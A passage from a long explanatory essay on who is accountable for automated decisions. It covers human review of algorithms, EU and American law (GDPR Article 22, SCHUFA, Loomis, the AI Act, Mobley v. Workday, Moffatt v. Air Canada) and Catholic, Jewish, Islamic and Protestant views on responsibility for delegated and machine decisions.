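2. People can't reliably correct them.
3. So the rules leave the danger in place while reassuring the public and shifting blame to junior staff.

He adds that agencies can praise an algorithm for outperforming people and then defend it by pointing to the people who check it. Austria's employment service, for example, advertised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

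Reviewers may fail because they have too little time, information or authority. The examples of the Allegheny staff and the experts who resisted bad advice in their own field support this explanation. Green accepts that better conditions are likely to bring some improvement, and mentions asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But he doubts that such measures can fully solve the problem. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. Governments also want algorithms for their consistency and reviewers for their flexibility, but don't say how much of one they would give up for the other.

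Some reviewers do catch errors, so the evidence doesn't support Green's second premise as a general claim. But it also doesn't justify a government in assuming that its own reviewers will catch them. None of these experiments varied staffing, time and authority together in a working office. A benefits agency could at least test the effect of time by randomly giving some reviewers two minutes a file and others thirty, then comparing how many planted errors they caught. If thirty minutes proved necessary, the agency would need fifteen times as many reviewers, and the software might no longer save money.

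Green proposes that agencies produce this kind of evidence before using an algorithm, and that the public then review and approve the plan. The proposal is sensible even if his second premise is too strong, because it requires the agency to show that its safeguard works. Tests of reviewers can't settle his remaining objection, that some systems are unjust however accurate they are. If it is wrong to stop people's income on suspicion alone, it is still wrong when a reviewer catches every software error, and her good record may make the practice harder to challenge.

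## Who answers in law for an automated decision

The cleaner whose payment the agency stopped can take legal action in two ways. She can object that a person, not a machine, should have judged her case, and she can claim money for the harm. These routes are independent, because an agency can break a rule against machine decisions and still reach the right result, or harm someone through a decision an official made by hand. European legislators have done most to develop the right against machine decisions, while several of the best-known recent claims for harm come from North America.

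### From a French law of 1978 to Article 22

In 1974 *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a judgment. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind a computer result used against them.

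The 1995 European Data Protection Directive adopted the rule for officials and companies. In 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), now the EU's main law on personal data, replaced the directive and kept the rule as Article 22. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan usually counts as significant, but choosing which advertisement they see usually doesn't.

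There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary to make or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can demand that a member of staff intervene, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards.

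The benefits agency would rely on a statute, because the cleaner has no contract with it and can hardly refuse consent when she needs the money. Her protection therefore depends a good deal on which safeguards Parliament considered suitable.

### What "solely" means

Almost any organisation can put an employee between the software and the letter announcing the decision. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, European data protection regulators warned that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

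The reviewer in the cleaner's case can override the suspension, so she passes the test of authority. She considers the data on her screen, but the data for February are missing. If she spends twelve minutes on each file, a court could rule either way. If she spends two, her approval would be hard to describe as more than a token gesture, and the experiments on reviewers give little reason to presume that a nominal check corrects errors.

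Dutch judges have applied the test to Uber. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes how four drivers went to court after Uber's systems flagged them for suspected fraud and their accounts were closed. Uber said that its staff had examined the cases, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

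Later that year the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some organisations that leave the final decision to others. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The German court that heard her case observed that a bank nearly always refuses a loan to a consumer whose score is too low.

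The EU Court of Justice held in December 2023 that SCHUFA's production of a credit score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the loan applicant an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could say that it had not made a decision. The court also held that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

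The ruling closes an obvious loophole but leaves the word "strongly" undefined. Suppose one bank rejects 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another rejects 60. SCHUFA has probably made a decision about the first bank's applicants but may not have made one about the second's, although it calculated both sets of scores in the same way. SCHUFA therefore can't know its own legal position unless it knows how its customers use its scores. A benefits agency that calculates its own scores faces a similar question about how strongly its reviewers rely on them, and it would count against the agency if the reviewers approved a high share of the system's results.

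American courts have been more permissive. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret method. Loomis argued that he could not test the score's accuracy and that it described a group of offenders instead of him. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because other factors independently supported it. The court held that judges may consider such a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

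The court also required the reports given to judges to carry written warnings, for example that the method is secret and that the score is based on data about groups. Such warnings may not be enough. A judge who is warned that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know whether it is too high or too low for a particular defendant, and reminders to verify didn't help Skitka's students. The French law of 1978 avoided this problem by barring the use of profiles in such judgments.

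### What the person is entitled to know

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't find out what produced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data.

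A company does not satisfy this duty by handing over a formula that its customer can't follow, but it doesn't have to describe every step of the calculation either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it can't simply refuse to give one. It must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

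From such an explanation, the cleaner might learn that she scored 83 and that the agency suspends payments at 80. She might also learn that she would have scored 48 if her declared and taxed earnings had matched in March, and 73 if she had not moved house. She could then see that the double pay in March had caused the trouble, and send the payslips that prove it. She would not learn why the director chose 80, or that the vendor had left a test on late wages out of its manual.

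The duty to explain a score is firmest where Article 22 applies. If the agency gives its reviewers enough time and information, their decisions are no longer solely automated, and the cleaner's claim to an explanation becomes weaker. She could still question a reviewer, but the reviewer may understand the score's weights no better than she does.

People have also used the GDPR's general right to see their own data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports on a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. The study looks at six Uber drivers who wanted to know how the company matched, paid and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of its automated systems. Drivers won a similar order against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ponce Del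 Castillo and le Bonniec warn that workers may find it harder to get such information if the EU adopts the changes the European Commission has proposed.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

The Commission published those changes in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement that organisations may make such decisions, but only under one of the three existing exceptions.

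The change of wording does not alter which of these decisions are allowed. Since the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 already forbids them unless an exception applies, which has the same effect as permitting them only when an exception applies. A person may still find it easier to assert a right than to complain that a company has exceeded a permission.

The Commission's other change would alter the outcome of some cases by letting an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the decision. Suppose a small lender receives 50 loan applications a week and has a loan officer with time to read them. Regulators have read "necessary" strictly, so the lender would currently struggle to justify leaving the decisions to software. Under the Commission's text, it could use software without showing that the officer would have done worse. The change would not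 help the benefits agency, because the agency relies on a statute.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, changed its position on this more than once. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that left Article 22 unchanged in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By 21 May a new draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), had reopened the article but restored the wording that gives people a right and kept the right to human intervention. However, its explanatory text still appears to adopt the Commission's view that a company may automate a decision that a human could make, and adds that the company should choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

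On 21 October the governments agreed their formal negotiating position. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary of that position by the law firm Lewis Silkin, covers cookies, research and breach notices but does not mention Article 22. The May draft therefore shows how the governments were approaching Article 22, but not necessarily what they agreed.

The Commission had wanted to let organisations refuse access requests from people who use the right for purposes other than protecting their data, which might well describe a driver collecting evidence against Uber. The governments' position would instead let an organisation charge for or refuse a request if it can demonstrate an abusive intention. Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause damage. Under that wording, a driver who makes one request to find out why Uber closed his account should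 be safe from refusal or a charge.

The European Parliament had not settled its position by 10 November. In June two of its committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members of Parliament have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, published by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Parliament must agree its own text before it can negotiate with the governments, and EU leaders hope to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027. The present Article 22 applies until a new law takes effect.

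### Duties to make the review real

Article 22 mainly regulates decisions made without human involvement, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers decisions that people help make. It classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, score borrowers, or help public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits.

Article 14 of the act requires the provider, which builds the system, to design it so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the cleaner's case, the vendor would struggle to show that it complied with Article 14 if its software could not show a reviewer the gap in February. The agency would struggle to show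 that it complied with Article 26 if it gave the reviewer two minutes per file, although the article sets no minimum time and a dispute would probably be about what "support" includes.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of one of these systems to make a decision that significantly affects her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must tell her what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the right in Article 22, this right applies even when a human reviews the decision, so an agency can't weaken it by improving its reviews.

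None of this helps the cleaner yet, because in June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Articles 14 and 26, but it applies only to systems the act classifies as high-risk, so it is unlikely to help much before that classification takes effect.

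Apart from any delay, the act is also limited to AI systems, and excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt, which divided annual income by 26. The GDPR doesn't have this gap, because Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects only people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, whether or not they are employees. A platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated systems, must give them the authority to override decisions, and may not punish them for doing so. The ban on punishment addresses a problem that the general duties of oversight miss, since a reviewer who has the authority to override a decision may still be afraid to use it.

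A human must decide whether to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or compensate the worker. Member states must write these duties into national law by 2 December 2026.

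American workers have depended more on state law. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A California law on AI-only firing followed in September 2026. As with Article 22, applying rules of this kind means deciding whether the software acted alone if, for example, a manager receives a list of ten workers it has selected for dismissal and signs it after a minute.

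### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor as agent

A person who wants compensation must find somebody the law will hold liable, and the obvious choice is usually the organisation she dealt with. Derek Mobley instead sued Workday, a company whose software screens job applicants, for discrimination in February 2023. Mobley, who is black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and all of them rejected him. He could have sued each company over a single rejection, but he believed that the same tools had caused them all.

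American employment law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not the employer. But the federal statutes on race, age and disability define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, points to those definitions in setting out the claim. Mobley's argument runs as follows:

1. An employer's agent is liable for discrimination in the work that the employer delegates to it.
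2. Rejecting some candidates and advancing others is traditionally the employer's work.
3. Workday's customers delegate that work to its tools.
4. So Workday is liable if the tools discriminate.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted this as a plausible legal theory. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) notes that she dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an "employment agency", a term for businesses that find workers for employers. The third premise mattered most in her ruling, which, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains, relied heavily on how much decision-making authority the tools allegedly had. A company that sells an employer a spreadsheet doesn't become the employer's agent when the employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants, because the employer still does the sorting.

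In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. On 22 June 2026 she granted parts of Workday's motion to dismiss but allowed claims under California's civil rights law to continue as well. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that she found a sufficient link to the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there. FMG Law adds that she allowed the theory that the tools use proxies for disability, such as gaps in work history, to proceed.

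These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and the company says that the tools evaluate qualifications while its customers choose whom to hire. A jury might accept this defence if the evidence shows that recruiters regularly read the files of low-ranked applicants. If recruiters seldom did, the defence would look much like SCHUFA's. The American agent theory and the EU Court's reading of "decision" come from unrelated bodies of law, but both make a vendor's legal position depend on how closely its customers follow its scores or rankings.

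An employer is liable for a discriminatory result whether it built the screening tool or bought it, even if the vendor is also liable. The employer and vendor may agree by contract who ultimately bears the cost, but that agreement doesn't bind the applicant.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada tried a bolder defence in a much smaller case. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website said the airline did not give refunds after travel. When he applied, Air Canada refused to pay.

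Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. Moffatt, the customer, received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is hard to see how one could rule otherwise, since a chatbot has no legal personality and no money to pay damages.

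Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, sees Air Canada's and Workday's defences as two ways of denying that the company made the decision. Air Canada attributed the outcome to software that supposedly acted alone, and Workday attributes it to people who supposedly made up their own minds. This is a persuasive account of how institutions avoid blame, and it fits what happened to Elish's operators. But Air Canada's defence was the weaker one, because it could not have succeeded on any facts. Workday's might be true of customers who review applications properly, so that case needs evidence about what recruiters do.

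### Defective software and a missing directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, software, including AI, counts as a product. Since 1985 manufacturers have been strictly liable for injuries caused by defects in their products, so the victim needn't prove carelessness, but lawyers disagreed about whether this covered software. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

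Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, through an update or the system's continued learning, if it still controls the product. The maker of Matthias's learning lift would therefore not automatically escape liability if the lift injured somebody. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one.

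But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised damage to mental health), damage to property, and the loss of private data, not purely financial loss or discrimination. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program can sue under it, but the cleaner and Mobley can't use it to sue over a stopped payment or a lost job.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have extended to fault-based claims against people or companies under national law. A claimant could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If she proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's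 ordinary rules of proof still apply to these claims.

A person can also seek damages under the GDPR itself, including for distress, if an organisation harmed her by breaching the regulation. If the benefits agency suspended the cleaner's payment by an unlawful automated decision, she would rely on both legal routes. She would first prove that the agency had no right to decide that way, and then claim damages for the resulting harm.

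### Liability without blame, and blame without liability

Suppose the cleaner wins and the agency repays her with interest within a week, which settles its liability for the payment. The court only had to compare what she received with what the law entitled her to. It did not ask whether the reviewer should have been suspicious of double pay, or whether the director should have suspended people before checking their cases. Both or neither may be to blame, and the agency's payment gives nobody a reason to find out.

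The vendor's product manager, who kept the test on late wages out of the manual, is almost certainly to blame, but the cleaner would have difficulty getting any money from her or from the vendor. The cleaner has no contract with either. Many legal systems are reluctant to make a careless person compensate a stranger for purely financial loss, and the new product rules don't cover such loss. If the agency runs the software on its own computers, the vendor may never have handled the cleaner's data, in which case she has no claim against it under the GDPR. The withdrawn directive would have helped her prove her case, but it left national law to decide whether the vendor owed her a duty. The agency could sue the vendor over the misleading manual, but any damages would go to the agency.

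## Religious critiques

In the cleaner's case, the vendor's product manager hid a test result and may never be punished for it. Religious thinkers have long dealt with wrongs that escape the courts, because they believe that people answer to God for their actions, or that an act shapes the later life of the person who did it. Most of the teachings they now apply to automated systems long predate computers and concern orders, delegated power and intention.

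### Leo XIV on conscience and classification

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, to AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the date of signing as 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial workers. The argument about automated decisions runs through several chapters. In outline, it is this:

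1. People have dignity before they achieve anything, so no measure of performance can add to it or reduce it.
2. Judging a person in a way that respects this dignity takes conscience, mercy and the hope that people change.
3. AI systems have no conscience, and do not know mercy or this hope.
4. The way a tool classifies people already contains choices that other people made.
5. So people must answer for the tool at every stage, and must not entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to it.

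The first premise comes from paragraphs 50 to 53, the third from 99 and 102, and the fourth from 104. Leo discusses responsibility in paragraph 105 and irreversible decisions in 198 to 200. The argument depends on the second premise, because without it a scoring program's lack of conscience would matter no more than a measuring instrument's.

Leo bases dignity on the belief that God made human beings in his image, though secular philosophers defend equal dignity on other grounds. On this view, a score might indicate how likely the cleaner is to owe money, but the agency owes her the same consideration whatever her score. Few officials would disagree, but an agency that pays a claimant with 79 points on time and leaves one with 83 without rent money treats the second claimant's need as less urgent for a reason unrelated to need. The first premise therefore permits scoring but not every use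 of a score.

The fourth premise fits the cleaner's case well. A designer decided that a demand for repayment would count as fraud, and the agency can't defend that category by pointing out that the computer applied it to everyone.

### What Leo took from earlier texts

The words about mercy come from Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), he urged technologists, philosophers and theologians to be cautious about delegating judgments to algorithms. These algorithms use data about people's past behaviour, which companies often collect in secret and which prejudice can distort. He said that algorithms must not exclude "the hope that people are able to change". At the G7 summit in June 2024, he gave the example of software that helps judges decide which prisoners may serve their sentences at home. The software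 uses fixed categories, but prisoners can surprise the people who judge them.

This objection is stronger against a sentencing score than against the cleaner's fraud score. A prisoner with a long record may need someone to consider that he has changed, but the cleaner did nothing wrong and needs accuracy more than mercy. The Dutch parents who made a mistake on a form did need mercy, yet the officials all had consciences and still reclaimed a full year's allowance from them. People can also build some mercy into a rule, for example by deleting debts from the data after five years. Leo could answer that such a rule spares only the people its writer thought of, which is a good reason to let a reviewer depart from it.

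The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on AI that Pope Francis commissioned, says that human worth does not depend on skills or success. An unborn child, an unconscious person and an old person who is suffering all have it. The note says that only human beings are moral agents, since only they act freely and accept the consequences. It concedes that learning systems make it difficult to determine who is responsible for a bad result, and asks for accountability at each stage of a decision. It holds that people who use AI for a task and follow its results remain responsible for the power they delegated.

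This partly answers Matthias. An organisation can appoint the responsible people beforehand, so it doesn't have to find someone who foresaw the particular error. But the appointment means little if those people can't do the job, like the reviewer who has two minutes for each file.

Global Catholic's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a sympathetic commentary, lists the claim that AI is not morally neutral as the first of the encyclical's new ideas. This seems to overstate the claim's novelty, because the Vatican had already written in 2025 that technical products reflect the worldview of those who develop, own, use and regulate them. Leo adds more on private power. He draws on subsidiarity, the principle that larger bodies should leave smaller ones to do what they can. Catholics have traditionally invoked it against governments, but Leo applies it to companies and platforms that set the terms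 on which people find work or access services.

In paragraph 107 he extends this to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on the values people want them to have. Giving a machine good values is not enough if a few companies decide in private which values those are. Even if the vendor in the benefits case aligned its software perfectly with the agency's goal of closing files, the cleaner would still miss her rent payment.

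Paragraph 150 discusses workers directed by machines. Automation can take away their skills, put them under surveillance and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks. According to Global Catholic, Leo wants employers who automate to make verifiable commitments to protect jobs and retrain staff. John Paul II taught in 1981 that work exists for the worker and not the worker for work, so a warehouse picker can object to a job that consists of obeying a handset, even if it pays well. Pope Francis illustrated the same idea with a story about the Tower of Babel, in which people wept when a brick fell but said nothing when a worker fell.

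### How far "irreversible" reaches

Leo's rule covers weapons, since he insists on effective human control over any decision to kill. A 20-second check of a name on the Lavender list would hardly meet that requirement.

It is less clear what else is irreversible. In the broadest sense everything is, since nobody can give the cleaner back the April she lost, and in the narrowest sense only death is. A more useful test is whether the organisation could later put the person roughly where she would have been. Stopping a payment on Monday and restoring it on Wednesday is reversible by this test, unless she has lost her flat in the meantime. A Dutch court can award damages to the children of the mother who twice lost her home, but it can't change the childhood they had.

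On this test, the same suspension of payments may be reversible for a claimant with savings and irreversible for one without. An agency would need to find out whether each claimant had savings before letting software act, and agencies that automate to save money seldom want to do that. It would be simpler to let the software continue or restore payments by itself but allow only a person to stop them.

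The rule also needs a limit in the other direction. An implanted defibrillator shocks a patient's heart without consulting a doctor, and waiting for one could be fatal. Leo's reasons don't apply to the device, because it makes no judgment about the patient as a person, and a doctor had already decided that he needed it. His reasons apply best where someone imposes a serious loss on a person after judging her or weighing her interests against other people's. "Irreversible" would then cover deportations, evictions and the removal of children from their parents, as well as air strikes. It would probably not cover a single rejected job application, though a hundred rejections by the same software might do as much lasting damage.

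Global Catholic objects from within the Church that Leo treats the technology industry as more uniform than it is, overlooks people in it who work on safety for reasons close to his own, and leaves the practical arrangements vague. It also doubts his comparison of the digital revolution to the Tower of Babel because, unlike Babel, which had one plan, the digital revolution has no single architect.

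Leo's other biblical image, of Nehemiah rebuilding the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a stretch to repair, suits responsibility better. But a gap in responsibility is harder to see than a hole in a wall. In the cleaner's case, the vendor and the agency could each assume that late wages were the other's concern. Catholic moral theology offers a more precise way to judge such cases. It distinguishes people who share a wrongdoer's purpose from people who only contribute to the act, and the responsibility of the second group depends on how closely they contributed and why. The visiting officer's drive to the cleaner's flat is a remote contribution and easy to excuse.

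### Jewish law on the messenger and the courtyard

Under Jewish law, someone can appoint an agent to buy a field or even contract a marriage, and the agent's act counts as the sender's own. The Talmud, the main record of early rabbinic debate, makes an exception for wrongdoing (Kiddushin 42b). Sefaria's study collection *The Algorithm Ate My Homework* includes the passage, in which a competent adult starts a damaging fire because someone sent him to do it. The rabbis hold the messenger liable and ask whose words he should have listened to, the Master's or the student's. God had forbidden the act, so another person's instruction could not excuse it.

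This rule is strict on people who obey. A reviewer who knows that a suspension is wrong can't pass the guilt to the director who set her quota, let alone to the software that recommended it. Some medieval commentators limited the rule to messengers who know that the act is wrong, because only they can choose between Master and student. On their view, if an officer carries out a wrongful instruction without knowing it is wrong, whoever sent him is liable.

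A program cannot choose between Master and student. The rabbis discussed a similar agent, a courtyard, in Bava Metzia 10b. A courtyard can acquire property for its owner, and one explanation is that it acts as his agent. But then a thief whose courtyard "takes" a stolen animal could plead that there is no agency for wrongdoing. Two rabbis reject this defense for different reasons. Ravina says that the rule covers only agents to whom the prohibition itself applies, and no commandment applies to a courtyard. Rav Sama says that it covers only agents who can decide whether to act, and a courtyard can't keep an animal out.

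In the Talmud, the views of Ravina and Rav Sama lead to different verdicts when a priest, who may not marry a divorced woman, sends an ordinary Israelite to betroth one for him. Ravina would hold the priest guilty of the transgression because the prohibition does not apply to the messenger. Rav Sama would not, because the messenger could refuse to go.

In a responsum, a rabbi's written answer to a question of religious law, Nevins (2019) asked whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf, including work on the Sabbath. Nevins concluded that liability stays with the person who appointed the machine, because present machines have neither obligations nor free will (passage printed in Scribe Quarterly, 2025). The responsum compares whipping a self-driving car for killing a pedestrian to punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat, and treats both as absurd.

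The two tests could give different results for later systems. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models refused some instructions to cheat. If a future agent could refuse in whatever sense Rav Sama had in mind, his test might release the person who deployed it from responsibility, but Ravina's would not unless someone showed that the commandments applied to a program.

The passage in Scribe Quarterly also considers treating a machine as an animal, whose owner's degree of responsibility depends on how it usually behaves. Under biblical and rabbinic law, the owner of an ox that gores another ox pays half the damage on each of the first three occasions and the full damage after that, since by then he knows that his ox tends to gore. An agency that had seen a tribunal set aside three of its automated debts would be in the position of an owner whose ox had already gored three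 times.

An article in Public Discourse, an American journal of conservative opinion, compares chatbots to the golem, an artificial man of Jewish legend. In the Talmudic story, a rabbi recognises such a creature because it can't answer him. The article argues that chatbots can answer, but only superficially, because no creator gave them a soul, and that whoever releases one is responsible for what it does. It adds that an American summary of agency law likewise treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it. This is consistent with the ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, where the alleged agent was the company, not its program.

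The most awkward objection comes from the discussion of fire. If someone sends a fire with a small child or a person of unsound mind, whom the law does not bind, the sender is exempt in a human court and guilty only before Heaven. So a court cannot necessarily make people pay for whatever an unaccountable agent does for them. One rabbi limited the exemption to a sender who handed over a glowing coal, which the child then fanned. A sender who handed over a flame would have to pay, because the damage was certain. Another rabbi thought the sender was exempt even then. On the first view, letting software draw up a list for investigators is like handing over a coal, while letting it stop payments is like handing over a flame.

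Shammai the Elder, unlike some other rabbis, held that a man who sends another to kill is liable for the death. He cited the prophet who told King David that he had killed Uriah, though David had only arranged for Uriah to die in battle.

### Islamic law on reason, trust and causes

Muslim jurists start from *taklif*, the duty that God places on people who have reason and have reached maturity. A saying of the Prophet Muhammad exempts the sleeper until he wakes, the child until he grows up and the insane person until he recovers. A machine has no reason in this sense and no duty to God, so it cannot take on a person's duty.

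In Islam, authority is a trust (*amana*). In the Quran (33:72), God offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it, but humans accept it. Another verse (4:58) commands people to deliver trusts to those entitled to them and to judge with justice. The medieval jurist Ibn Taymiyya took this verse to mean that a ruler betrays the public if he gives an office to someone unfit when a better candidate is available. Applied to automation, this means an official may use a machine as a helper but still answers to God for the judgment, and does wrong himself if he gives the machine work it is unfit to do.

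Jurists also divide liability by distinguishing the person who directly does a harm from someone who causes it indirectly. In an example from the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, one man digs a well in a public road and another throws somebody's animal into it. Only the thrower owes compensation. A direct doer is liable even for unintended damage, while an indirect causer is usually liable only if he was at fault. The code also attributes an act to the person who did it rather than the person who ordered it, unless the person who gave the order used compulsion.

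Applied mechanically, these rules would be hard on the reviewer, who might count as the direct doer because she approved the suspension. The director and the vendor would then be in the position of the men who dug the well. This would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If the software suspended payments without a reviewer, there would be no direct doer capable of bearing liability, and the claim would have to be made against whoever was at fault in setting up the software.

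However, jurists in this tradition can hold a person who indirectly causes a harm more responsible than the person who directly commits it, especially when the first deceives the second. If witnesses lie and a judge has an innocent man executed, many jurists hold the witnesses liable, not the judge or the executioner who relied on them. The vendor's product manager resembles such a witness because the agency's staff relied on her incomplete manual.

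Scholars today apply these ideas to AI in different ways. In August 2025 muftis, who issue opinions on religious law, met in Cairo to discuss AI and their work, and concluded that it could assist a mufti but not replace him. Ezieddin Elmahjub, a legal scholar in Qatar, argued in 2023 that Muslims should judge AI by *maslaha*, the good or public interest. He finds two versions of it in Islamic thought. One weighs benefits and harms, and could favour a system that helps many people while harming a few. The other treats certain duties as binding whatever the benefits. Two jurists could therefore agree that a machine bears no duty and still disagree about whether the agency may use one to decide who gets paid.

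### Protestants on technique and accountability

Jacques Ellul, a French lawyer, sociologist and lay theologian of the Reformed Church, doubted that people still chose the methods they used. In *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954), he used "technique" for every rational method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, from machines to advertising and office routines. He argued that once someone has measured which method works best, nobody really decides to use it. Surgeons perform a new operation because they can, and administrators process more files for the same reason. Each technique also creates problems that require another technique to solve. Ellul concluded that technique develops by its own logic and that people have become devices for recording its results.

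In a documentary released in 1992, Ellul asked who is to blame when a dam bursts. Geologists examined the ground, engineers drew the plans, workers built the dam and politicians chose the place. He answered that nobody is responsible, because the work is so divided, and that nobody is free either. Thompson would reject the claim that nobody is responsible, since one of those people may have known that the rock was weak. Ellul wanted Christians to see how technique governs them, not to resign themselves to it, and to practise "non-power", a willingness to refrain from some of what they are able to do.

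Egbert Schuurman, an engineer and philosopher in the Dutch Reformed tradition, objected that Ellul treated technology as independent, which no created thing is. He argued that God entrusts people with developing the world, so they can direct technology well or badly, and calling it autonomous gives them an excuse. The history of automation partly supports him, since the British government dropped its grading model after an outcry and Australia ended Robodebt. Ellul could reply that both governments reversed course only after the systems had hurt people, and that neither gave up automation in general.

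American evangelicals have put more weight on personal accountability. The public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in April 2019. Its signatories argue that God made only human beings in his image and will judge them for their own actions and for those of the tools they create. They therefore deny that people "can or should" cede moral accountability to any AI, including in war. The Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a short official summary of the encyclical, uses a similar pair of verbs about AI and responsibility.

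If accountability can't pass to a machine, nobody needs to forbid the transfer. But people can behave as if it had passed, by no longer checking a score or by telling a relative that the computer decided. A prohibition on transferring accountability makes sense if it is aimed at that pretence.

Protestants have their own reason to find the statement incomplete. Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian, argued in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) that groups act more selfishly than their members would alone, and that appeals to individual conscience can't correct this. On his view, somebody outside the departments needed the power to stop Robodebt, because reminding each employee of the last judgment wouldn't have stopped it.

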